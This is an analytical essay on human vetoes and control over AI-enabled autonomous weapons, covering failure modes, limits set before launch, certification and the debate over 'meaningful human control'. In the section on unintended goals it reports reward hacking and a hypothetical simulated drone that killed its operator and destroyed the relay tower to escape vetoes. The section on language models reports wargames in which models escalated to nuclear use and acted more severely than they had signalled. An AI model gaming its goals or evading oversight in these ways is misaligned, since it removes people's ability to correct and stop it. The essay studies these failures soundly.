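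Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, also admits that robots will outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. Elsewhere, Arkin proposes limiting these weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the demilitarized zone in Korea, and to high-intensity wars between states. Image recognition has improved greatly since Arkin wrote, but recognising a truck is easier than recognising that a soldier is trying to surrender.

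Whether a person should be able to intervene depends on more than accuracy. In *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, Kakko (2022) accepts that it is hard to prefer a person over an AI system for accuracy if each is right 99 times out of 100. Kakko still wants a person involved, because nobody can hold a machine responsible for the remaining error.

### When the operator knows less than the machine

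An operator can make matters worse even if the weapon's results vary widely. Suppose they see only a blurred picture and stop 30% of bad strikes and 20% of good ones. They are then 1.5 times as likely to stop a bad strike as a good one. At a spread of 2 they would need to be 3.5 times as likely, so their vetoes reduce the value of an average strike by 0.16. In some experiments, people who had to judge a target from memory did no better than guessing.

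Scharre reports that in 2016 a person and a computer playing chess together could still beat a computer alone, but not if they had only 30 to 60 seconds for each move. With so little time, the person added nothing and sometimes introduced errors. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similarly short time, about one minute.

But a person with less data than the machine may still know something important that the machine's data lacks. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no better view of the launch sites than the satellites, but he thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He reported a malfunction and was right, because the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. It is unclear what Soviet leaders would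 have done if he had reported an attack.

An operator's value therefore comes more from having information the machine lacks than from seeing the target better. In the American C-RAM system, for example, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, software tracks friendly aircraft and automatically blocks fire around them more reliably than people could. An operator must then confirm that the target is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and approve the shot.

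### How far one error can spread

The illustration so far treats each strike separately, but a shared fault can affect many strikes at once. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones one after another, and each strike has a 1% chance of being bad. If the errors are independent, there will be about 10 bad strikes, scattered through the campaign. Now suppose instead that a software flaw has a 1% chance of making every drone attack the wrong target. The average is still 10 bad strikes per campaign, but 99 out of 100 campaigns would have none, and one would have 1,000.

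An operator who can halt the remaining drones is far more useful in the second case. If they notice the problem after 20 bad strikes, they can prevent the other 980. In the first case, halting the drones after an error would prevent about 99 good strikes for every bad one. Scharre notes that people make mistakes too, but thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way.

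Scharre thinks human control limited the harm in the Patriot shootdowns. It did not save the three airmen, but people then recognised that something was wrong and stopped the system from repeating the error. A version that nobody could halt might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft. This is speculation, but some evidence supports it. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and soon after the loss of the Tornado, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet.

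A low error rate can also be falsely reassuring if a weapon has enough opportunities to fail. Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the invasion of Iraq. If a weapon mistakenly attacked one in every 10,000 friendly aircraft it observed, it would make 200 such attacks in 2 million observations.

The damage also depends on how far the weapon can travel and how many shots it carries, even when the software is the same. Scharre imagines three weapons with the same radar seeker and a flaw that makes it home in on the wrong objects. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen, so it has little time to find a wrong target, and the crew can decide not to fire another. Harpy can search for far longer but can hit only one target. The third weapon, an imaginary drone that carries several missiles and has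 no link to an operator, could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

If the imaginary drone needed approval for each strike, the operator could stop it after the first mistake. Scharre compares this to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. A veto has the same effect only if the operator can act before the next shot.

The value of a veto depends on unpredictability and scale rather than intelligence itself. Wood gives the example of an office thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels. If the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat may cool the room and make a visitor with a medical condition ill. Wood considers this thermostat under its owner's control even if the owner can set it only in the morning. The thermostat is intelligent and its results can surprise people, but it affects only one room, so few people need a veto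 over it. By contrast, a ship's defensive gun may follow rules that people wrote decades ago, but its crew badly needs a way to stop it if it starts firing at airliners.

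## How do intelligent military systems depart from what their users expect?

A military system departs from its users' expectations when it does something they would not have predicted from its orders and its test record. Not every failure is of this kind. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes two crashes of Anduril's Altius drones but gives no cause for either. In November 2025, one fell 8,000 feet to the ground after a US military plane released it over Florida, and another spiralled to earth in a separate test. Anduril traced the crash of another of its drones, the Ghost X, to a rotor problem, which could bring down a drone with even the simplest software.

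A veto is more valuable when the hardware works but the software does something unwanted. These failures usually come from unfamiliar conditions, deliberate deception, a badly specified goal, an unplanned interaction between systems, or a fault that a whole fleet shares.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Engineers train recognition software on thousands of labelled images until it usually gives the right label. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that a drone's software compares the camera's picture with examples loaded earlier and steers towards a match, but does not understand the situation as an operator would. If the picture resembles none of the examples, the software may still label it, and may give that label a high confidence score.

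In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described experimental targeting software that had learned to find a single missile in images taken from an oblique angle. When it had to find several missiles in images taken from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time, but it estimated its accuracy at about 90%.

Weather can have a similar effect. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven, an American targeting system that uses AI, was roughly 60% accurate, but that its accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) also gives a figure of roughly 60% for Maven, but this may repeat the older one, so Maven could be better by now.

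War also brings conditions that designers did not plan for. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion, Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Anduril answered that everyone had trouble with jamming at the time. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* relays a later statement in which the company said that electronic warfare had left many drones hitting their targets only 10 to 15% of the time. Anduril redesigned the Ghost and delivered the new version in December 2023.

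### Deception

An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Enemies can also fool simple systems such as the T-5 torpedo, but users know what triggers these systems and can guess what a trick would look like. With learned software, a change that people would barely notice can alter the result, and even the software's designers may not know which changes will have this effect.

A civilian experiment shows how odd these errors can be. In 2017, Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT 3D-printed a turtle with a specially designed pattern on its surface. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and recognised it as a turtle in only 2.

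Military tricks are usually cruder. Russia has laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers, and Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this made it hard for many recognition models to identify a plane. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of camouflaged targets. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which eight US marines tried to reach and touch a robot without its cameras detecting them. Engineers had spent six days training it to recognise marines walking around. All eight reached the robot, including two who somersaulted for 300 metres, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed as a fir tree.

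In these cases the software failed to detect something, which mostly hurts the side using it. Civilians are in more danger when an enemy makes the software detect a target that is not there. Suppose an army puts an inflatable tank beside a clinic. A pilot might notice it wobbling in the wind and turn away, but a drone with no link to an operator would attack if the shape matched a tank's.

### Goals met in unintended ways

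Designers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they reward the software for something they can measure. The software may then score well without doing what they intended. OpenAI published a civilian example in 2016 from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The software drove its boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet the software scored about 20% more than human players on average.

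The best-known military example is hypothetical. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator for vetoing a strike. After it lost points for that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's commands. Hamilton later said that this was a thought experiment and that the air force had never run such a simulation.

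There is little military evidence of autonomous systems pursuing their assigned goals in ways their users didn't intend. Most attack drones in Ukraine have few ways to fail like this, because their software only recognises an object and steers towards it. Software that plans a whole mission has more ways to do so. If a planner were scored on the number of vehicles its drones destroyed, it might send them after abandoned trucks, which are easy to hit but no longer matter.

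### Unplanned interactions

Two systems that each pass their own tests can still fail when they operate together. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat from a rival manufacturer hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, as Reuters reported from videos of the test. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) calls it apparently the first high-profile accident between two drone vessels.

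A few weeks earlier, a crewed support boat was towing another drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain went into the water but survived. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomous software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of those suppliers, L3Harris, which defended its product.

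That explanation comes from one anonymous source, and neither boat was attacking anything. Still, the people on the support boat were within a rope's length of the machine and could not stop it in time. The number of pairs of machines that could interfere with each other also grows faster than the number of machines. Ten machines form 45 pairs, and 30 form 435.

### Faults that a fleet shares

Machines that run the same software can all fail at once. In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's control software. According to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than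 a dozen stopped. Anduril confirmed that several vessels needed a tow because of a software fault, and said it fixed the fault before testing resumed.

Idling is a fairly safe way to fail, although the drifting boats were a hazard to other vessels. Their rejection of inputs matters more for a veto, because an abort command is also an input. If a fault made an armed fleet ignore commands while it kept attacking, its operators would have no veto even with a perfect radio link.

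Aircraft can share a software fault even when the software wasn't produced by machine learning. On 6 April 2026, the US Air Force lost a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, shortly after take-off. The autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the autopilot was newly designed for the prototype. Any other aircraft with the same version could have made the same error. Flights resumed only after safety reviews and software changes.

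Fleets are also growing, so a shared fault could affect more machines at once. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

### Reliable guidance in narrow tasks

AI guidance has also worked well, especially where a person picks the target and the software only guides the drone to it. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises research by CSIS, which found that guidance software raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. The software needs neither a stable radio link nor a highly skilled pilot. One or two drones are now often enough for a target that used to take eight or nine.

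In September 2026, the Ukrainian defence ministry tested AI drone guidance from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Teams needed two hits in up to three attempts to pass. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that six of the seven passed. The ministry also said that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, though this may be partly because Ukraine was using many more such drones.

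The pass mark was low. A drone that hits on half its attempts would pass this test half the time, and one that hits on 80% would pass about 90% of the time. Six passes out of seven is roughly the expected result if the drones hit about three times in four, which fits the CSIS range.

Software can be dependable in one job and fail in another. Lattice, the software behind the stranded boats, had a perfect record in a US Army test against drones later in 2025, according to OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025). Other systems have also completed their tasks. In a Swedish demonstration in January 2026, a drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* notes that people had set the drone's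 limits and that a pilot stayed connected throughout but did not intervene. In October 2026, a Ukrainian ground robot drove 19 kilometres by itself on a supply mission, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026).

A drone's hit rate measures how often it strikes what it aimed at, not how often it aimed at the right thing. The published scenario for the Ukrainian test mentions one military vehicle and no civilian traffic, whereas Ukraine's Hornet drones have a harder task. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, said the Hornets were trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. He said Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards an area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them to targets as they find them. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind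 front lines*, reports analysts' view that the drones have made strikes more accurate, but gives no figure for mistaken strikes.

Better targeting software has not always reduced civilian casualties. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when the AI was introduced, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The AI may not have caused the increase, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed.

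### Language models as planners

Militaries have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for work that comes before a strike. Livingstone reports that Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets. The same article attributes a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in early 2026 to outdated data that people maintained, rather than to AI. A model that ranks targets from an outdated list can pass on the list's errors without malfunctioning. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces* reports that Ukraine is testing SPECTR, a system that automates headquarters tasks and predicts Russian manoeuvres. It is unclear whether SPECTR uses a language model.

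Language models can also direct the machines that carry out an attack. In February 2026, Wired reported a demonstration by Scout AI, an American start-up, in which a large model received a written order to destroy a truck. It passed instructions to smaller models on a ground vehicle and drones, which found the truck and blew it up. One success shows the method can work, but not how often such a chain of models would misread an order.

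A person who can veto a strike may still be unable to catch an error made in planning. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that talk of humans "in" or "on" the loop suits simple, linear systems and ignores what people do at earlier stages. An operator might confirm that a building matches the one on the target list and let the strike go ahead, with no way of knowing that a model had put the building on the list by mistake.

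The most detailed evidence about how language models act in a crisis comes from games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

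In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step, but a rule that occasionally made actions more severe, to imitate accidents, turned it into all-out war.

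GPT-5.2's behavior also changed the most with circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline, and lost every time it faced another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Someone who had watched only the games without a deadline would have thought it too cautious.

The models' announced intentions were also a poor guide to what they did. Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at middle and upper levels of escalation it usually did something more severe than it had signalled. However, the models were signalling to an enemy, so they had a reason to bluff, and they might be more candid with their own commanders.

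These results cannot show how likely a model is to escalate a real crisis. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The instructions gave some leaders risk-tolerant or unpredictable personalities and told some that their opportunity might not come again, which invites aggression. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. No people played the same games for comparison, and the models' makers have since released newer models.

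In a 2024 study that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was presented. The models' aggression makes it less likely that Payne's results come only from the design of one game. Their sensitivity to presentation suggests that a commander could get different advice by describing the same situation in different words.

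### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Testing finds many faults, but ruling out rare ones takes many trials. If software makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, an army that launched 2,200 drones a month, as Russia did with one model in September 2025, could still expect about two errors a month.

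These figures also hold only if the trials resemble the war. Suppose ten conditions affect what a drone recognises, such as the light, the weather and the angle of view, and each has five possible settings. That gives almost 9.8 million combinations, and testers running 100 trials a day would need about 267 years to try each one once. They can take a sample and run simulations, but they can only vary the conditions they have thought of.

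The software also changes after the tests. Anduril told Reuters that its teams send updates to drones in real time as users report problems. Hindustan Times reports that the YFQ-44A, an American uncrewed jet, has switched between two companies' control software in mid-flight, so the air force can load new tactics without changing the aircraft. Quick updates are useful when jamming methods keep changing in a war, but an update can fix one fault and introduce another, and the earlier test results no longer describe the software on the drone. A language model's good behaviour in a test may also not carry over to real use, because some current models can recognise a test, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

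Finally, an enemy looks for whatever the tests left out. After the defenders of Zaporizhzhia learned that Russian drones were targeting propane tanks, they changed how the tanks looked from the air. Russian developers can retrain the software on pictures of the disguised tanks, and the defenders can then change the disguise again. According to The Decoder, Ukrainian developers already design models to detect decoys and camouflage. But they can train the models only on tricks they have discovered, and they may not discover a new one until drones have hit the wrong target.

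## Can limits set before launch replace a veto?

Testing misses some errors, and the operator may lack the time, attention or radio link to stop them. An army can still restrict a weapon before launch so that an error does less harm. UN negotiators have listed several such limits.

Limits set before launch are attractive partly because supervision takes many people, and an army with that many operators to spare would have less need for autonomy. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) cites a formula for supervising robots safely that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and a safety officer. If each warhead counts as a payload, one attack drone needs three people and 200 drones need 401.

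### How many strikes one fault can cause

The harm a failing weapon could do before someone corrects it, which Scharre calls its "damage potential", depends partly on how many strikes it makes. That number has a simple upper limit:

*N ≤ r × T, and N ≤ M*

*N* is the number of strikes between the start of a fault and when a stop takes effect. The weapons can make at most *r* strikes per minute and carry *M* munitions, and stopping them takes *T* minutes.

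A loitering munition is a drone that searches for a target and destroys itself in the attack, so *M* is 1. It can make only one bad strike, however long people take to notice the fault. Suppose an army launches 200 of these drones, all with the same faulty classifier (the software that labels what the camera sees), and together they attack 10 targets a minute. If the operators need six minutes to notice the fault and halt the drones, up to 60 will strike. If the enemy jams the link, the operators can't halt them, and all 200 may strike.

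| Situation | Strikes per minute (*r*) | Minutes to stop (*T*) | Munitions (*M*) | Most strikes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loitering munition | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 drones, working link | 10 | 6 | 200 | 60 |
| 200 drones, jammed link | 10 | No stop possible | 200 | 200 |
| 200 drones attacking in the same minute | 200 | 6 | 200 | 200 |
| A batch of 20 drones, jammed link | 10 | No stop possible | 20 | 20 |

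Launching in batches limits the damage even without a link. The army sends 20 drones, checks what they hit, and then decides whether to send more. In this example, batches protect people better than a veto that takes six minutes to use. But the attack takes much longer, the first batch warns the enemy, and the army needs another way to see the results, such as a reconnaissance drone.

The formula counts strikes, not deaths, and one strike on a crowded bus can kill many people. It also gives only a maximum. If the classifier is wrong about one target in ten, about six of 60 strikes would hit the wrong target, though the operators would probably take longer to notice such a rare fault.

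### Limits on area, time and targets

A drone's fuel or battery limits its range no matter what its software does. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone can reach any point within 50 kilometres in half an hour, which is an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. In two and a half hours it can reach an area 25 times as large, because the area grows with the square of the flight time. A smaller battery therefore shrinks the area at risk, but it also gives the drone less time to find a proper target.

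Designers can also program a tighter boundary into the software, but this works only if the drone can locate itself accurately. If an enemy transmits false satellite navigation signals, the drone may cross the boundary while its instruments show it inside. A list of schools and hospitals that the drone must not strike has the same weakness, and it may also fail to protect a building that is missing or misplaced on the map.

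A timer that disarms the warhead is more dependable because it needs no outside signal. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon could stop, destroy itself or return if it leaves its permitted area, exceeds its time limit or malfunctions. These mechanisms can fail, and the rules on scattered mines allow for some that do not destroy themselves. A drone that explodes in the air can also injure people below, and one that only disarms itself leaves explosives on the ground. Malfunctions are harder to detect than breaches of time or area limits. A sensor can detect a failing motor, but a classifier that labels a bus as a tank with high confidence may pass every onboard check.

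A rule to attack only tanks has a similar problem, because the drone relies on the classifier to apply it. If the classifier labels a bus as a tank, the software treats the strike as permitted. A target limit is more reliable in a simple system such as Harpy, which homes in only on radar signals.

Even perfect recognition of tanks would not always be enough. Boulanin and colleagues point out that people and objects can gain or lose legal protection quickly, for example when soldiers surrender. They expect that weapons that target people will always need human supervision or approval. For weapons that attack only equipment, they accept that supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow cases, if other limits make users certain enough that civilians are safe. Armed forces can help keep civilians away by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or putting up barriers and warnings on land, but they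 can rarely clear a town of civilians.

Cook's test of human control considers how long a weapon can attack after people lose control of it, the area where it can attack, and its "discernment", meaning how well it distinguishes targets and judges the circumstances. Strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, does well because it flies for only a few minutes, within about 100 kilometres, and tracks a designated aircraft. A land mine can threaten people for decades and has almost no discernment, so it is likely to fail unless soldiers lay it where there are no civilians and remove it in time.

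This trade-off is risky for intelligent systems. Under Cook's test, better target recognition could justify a longer flight over a larger area, but recognition is the hardest part for testers to verify, and enemies try to deceive it. It would be safer to limit flight time, area and ammunition as if recognition might fail completely.

Another limit is to forbid the software to learn or change its mission during use. The drone then flies with the software the testers examined, but that software may still mislabel a scene they never tried. The limit also rules out updates in flight that might help against a new jamming method. And if an army captures a village while its drones are on their way there, a fixed mission may lead them to attack the army's own vehicles. A better rule would stop the software from widening its mission but let people narrow or cancel it.

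### What a weapon does when the link fails

Designers must also choose what a drone does when it loses its operator's signal. Depending on its settings, an ordinary drone can hover, land immediately or fly home, according to Monitor.hr's *Kad dron odluči otići "na svoju ruku"*. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) gives the example of the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone that lands itself at an emergency airfield. An attack drone can also continue its attack, or shut down if it stops receiving a signal.

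| Default when the link fails | What the enemy gains by jamming | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to a target a person chose | Little | Nobody can react to a late change |
| Continue searching for a target | Little | Nobody has judged the target |
| Return | The attack fails, but the drone may fly again | The drone gets lost or brings a live warhead back |
| Loiter | A delay, or a failed attack if the battery runs out | The drone is exposed and eventually needs another default |
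| Shut down unless a signal keeps arriving | The attack fails and the drone is probably lost | The drone falls wherever it happens to be |

Suppose 100 drones are approaching targets their operators have chosen, and jamming cuts off 60 of them. With a working link, the operators would have called off one attack in ten because of something they saw late in the approach. If the 60 drones continue, they make 54 sound strikes and 6 bad ones. If they return or shut down, they avoid the 6 bad strikes but lose the 54 sound ones.

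If drones abort by default when they lose contact with their operators, heavy jamming could cancel most of an army's attacks. Many Ukrainian drones instead continue to the target the operator chose. Former drone operator Dmytro Zhluktenko, according to UNIAN, describes all the systems now at the front as largely having a human in the loop. That fairly describes who chooses the target, but the operator of a jammed drone cannot abort the attack.

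Automatic return can also fail under jamming. Monitor.hr notes that it depends on working satellite navigation and a compass, and an enemy who jams the control link may jam the navigation too.

An abort command works only if it reaches the drone. A drone that shuts down when it stops receiving a signal avoids this weakness, because jamming the signal also stops the drone. If the 200 drones in the earlier example each shut down after ten seconds without a signal, they would make about two more strikes in total after being jammed. Without that limit, they could make all 200.

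However, this lets the enemy stop the attack with a jammer. A steep dive can also break the Hornet's satellite link, so its designers would have to allow a loss of signal long enough for the dive, and the operator would have no veto during that time. The shutdown would also need its own circuit, because a software fault like the one that made American drone boats reject their inputs in May 2025 might otherwise disable it.

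The default can also change during a flight. Boulanin and colleagues note that a weapon may need less supervision on the way to its target area than when it is armed and searching there. A drone could return if it loses contact before a person has chosen a target, and continue if it loses contact afterwards. People would still approve every target but would sometimes lose the power to abort.

### Pausing an attack instead of cancelling it

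An operator who can only cancel a whole attack may hesitate to act on a suspicion. Herrmann observes that people prefer to let a process run when an emergency stop would cause a costly interruption and a slow restart. Herrmann proposes brief interventions, which suspend or adjust an automated process without shutting it down.

One example is an assistant that brakes a truck automatically to prevent collisions. It can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the road just ahead, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann suggests a button that would suspend the assistant for a set time, after which it would resume by itself.

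A similar control could make a drone hold its fire while an ambulance passes, or temporarily raise the confidence threshold for an attack. In the example of 200 drones, the operators might want six minutes of evidence before cancelling the attack but only two before pausing it. Pausing after two minutes would reduce the maximum number of strikes from 60 to 20. But the pause could last only as long as the drones' batteries, and it would come too late for any drone in the final moments of its dive.

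Resuming automatically after a pause suits a truck's brakes, which protect people when they are on. It is more dangerous for an attack drone, because the attack would go ahead if the operator were busy or the operator's link were jammed when the pause ended. An attack should therefore stay paused until a person restarts it, but a ship's missile defences might reasonably resume by themselves.

Herrmann also recommends treating frequent interventions as a sign that the system needs a permanent change. If operators pause drones whenever it snows, for instance, engineers should fix the software or bar its use in snow. Herrmann identified the types of intervention by analysing civilian systems, not by running experiments, so it is only a guess that weapon operators would pause sooner than they would cancel.

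### Certification in place of control

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed "meaningful human certification" in the Technology and Society article as an alternative to meaningful human control. She argues that people under time pressure make too many errors for their control to be meaningful. In 1994, for example, American F-15 pilots over Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board.

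Certification would have two parts. Senior people would certify in advance that a target is legitimate and specify the conditions under which the military may attack it. The weapon's makers and military buyers would have to prove that it can identify and engage such targets significantly better than people in similar circumstances. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile meets this standard for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets, but that weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets did not meet it in 2019.

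The air war over Yugoslavia in 1999 shows why certifying a target in advance may not be enough. In May, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the planners had faulty maps and their review missed the error. The satellite-guided bomb hit the coordinates they had given it. Three weeks earlier, an F-15E officer had caught a similar error through the missile's camera and spared a church. Cummings objects that pilots have little time for such judgments and often get them wrong. That is a reason not to rely on a final visual check alone, but such a check can still catch errors that planners missed.

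Proving that a weapon is better than people takes a lot of evidence. Suppose trained crews misidentify 2% of targets and a new weapon misidentifies 1%. In 300 trials each, the crews would average six errors and the weapon three. But by chance, the crews would do at least as well as the weapon in about one such comparison in five. Testers would also have to reproduce the fear, fatigue and confusion of combat to make the comparison fair.

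Experience with self-driving cars suggests that simulations would miss important faults. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) sorted crashes reported in California in 2023 by cause. In half of them, the self-driving cars were hit from behind, possibly after braking for obstacles that did not exist. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by others, 10% involved objects the cars missed, and 7% came from bad plans. Cummings says developers had anticipated only the last two causes, which together accounted for 17% of the crashes.

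The share of crashes caused by imaginary obstacles is uncertain, because a car can brake for a good reason and still be hit from behind. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings gives a lower estimate of about 20%, twice the share caused by missed objects. Either way, road use revealed a major problem that developers had not expected. Cummings therefore wants governments to build physical test ranges for military AI, and warns that the United States has instead cut its AI testing workforce.

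Cummings would prohibit generative AI, which includes language models, in any form of weapon control until researchers can predict its errors. Much of the evidence for this concerns GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. But a lower average error rate would not fully answer the objection, because users would still need to know when the remaining errors were likely. Cummings also concedes that such systems probably cannot become safe enough for use through simulation alone. They also need exposure to real conditions, which a weapon cannot safely get in a war. Test ranges would help, but only with the conditions that testers can reproduce.

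Certification can also make a veto more reliable. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by an American AI policy group, calls for certifying weapons before the military awards a contract, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Developers would have to document their tests, known failures and suitable uses. Testers could also measure how long an abort takes and check what the weapon does when jammed.

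## Is a veto enough for meaningful human control, and is it always needed?

Certifying a weapon, limiting its flight and letting an operator stop it are all forms of human control, but people disagree about which are enough. Most of the dispute concerns the phrase "meaningful human control", which has broad support. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof (2019) observes that nobody knows what it means in practice.

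### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in April 2013. A British minister had just told parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the system properly applied the law of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argues that somebody always sets at least some of a weapon's parameters, so a promise of "human control" could mean very little. The group called instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

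The group set three requirements. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why each target was proposed. Starting the attack must require "a positive action by a human operator". The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. A veto alone fails the second requirement, because the weapon attacks if the operator does nothing.

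However, launching a weapon can itself be the positive action. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats, discusses artillery shells that search a small area for vehicles. If the area is small and the search is short, the commander can be expected to know what else the shell might hit. The memo also warns that a person "in" or "on" the loop may have no meaningful control, for example if they press a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else. The operator's knowledge therefore matters as much as whether they approve or veto.

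The phrase "meaningful human control" became a major theme in May 2014, when delegations from 87 countries attended the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. But many people dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says this left it unclear whether people had to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Article 36 (2016) says it coined the phrase and that different groups have since used it in different ways. However, Amoroso and Tamburrini, two members of Sharkey's committee, cite an earlier use from a 2001–02 article on robotic warfare in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*.

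In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper, the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 explain in more detail what such control requires. They start from the premises that it is unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that pressing a button on a computer's cue, without understanding why, is not really control. They then name four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the setting; timely human action and the ability to intervene in time; and accountability.

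A veto provides only part of meaningful human control, and it may not have to be exercised by a human. For systems that act faster than people can, Roff and Moyes accept timely intervention by another system or process. They also want anyone who could have intervened but did not to be identifiable.

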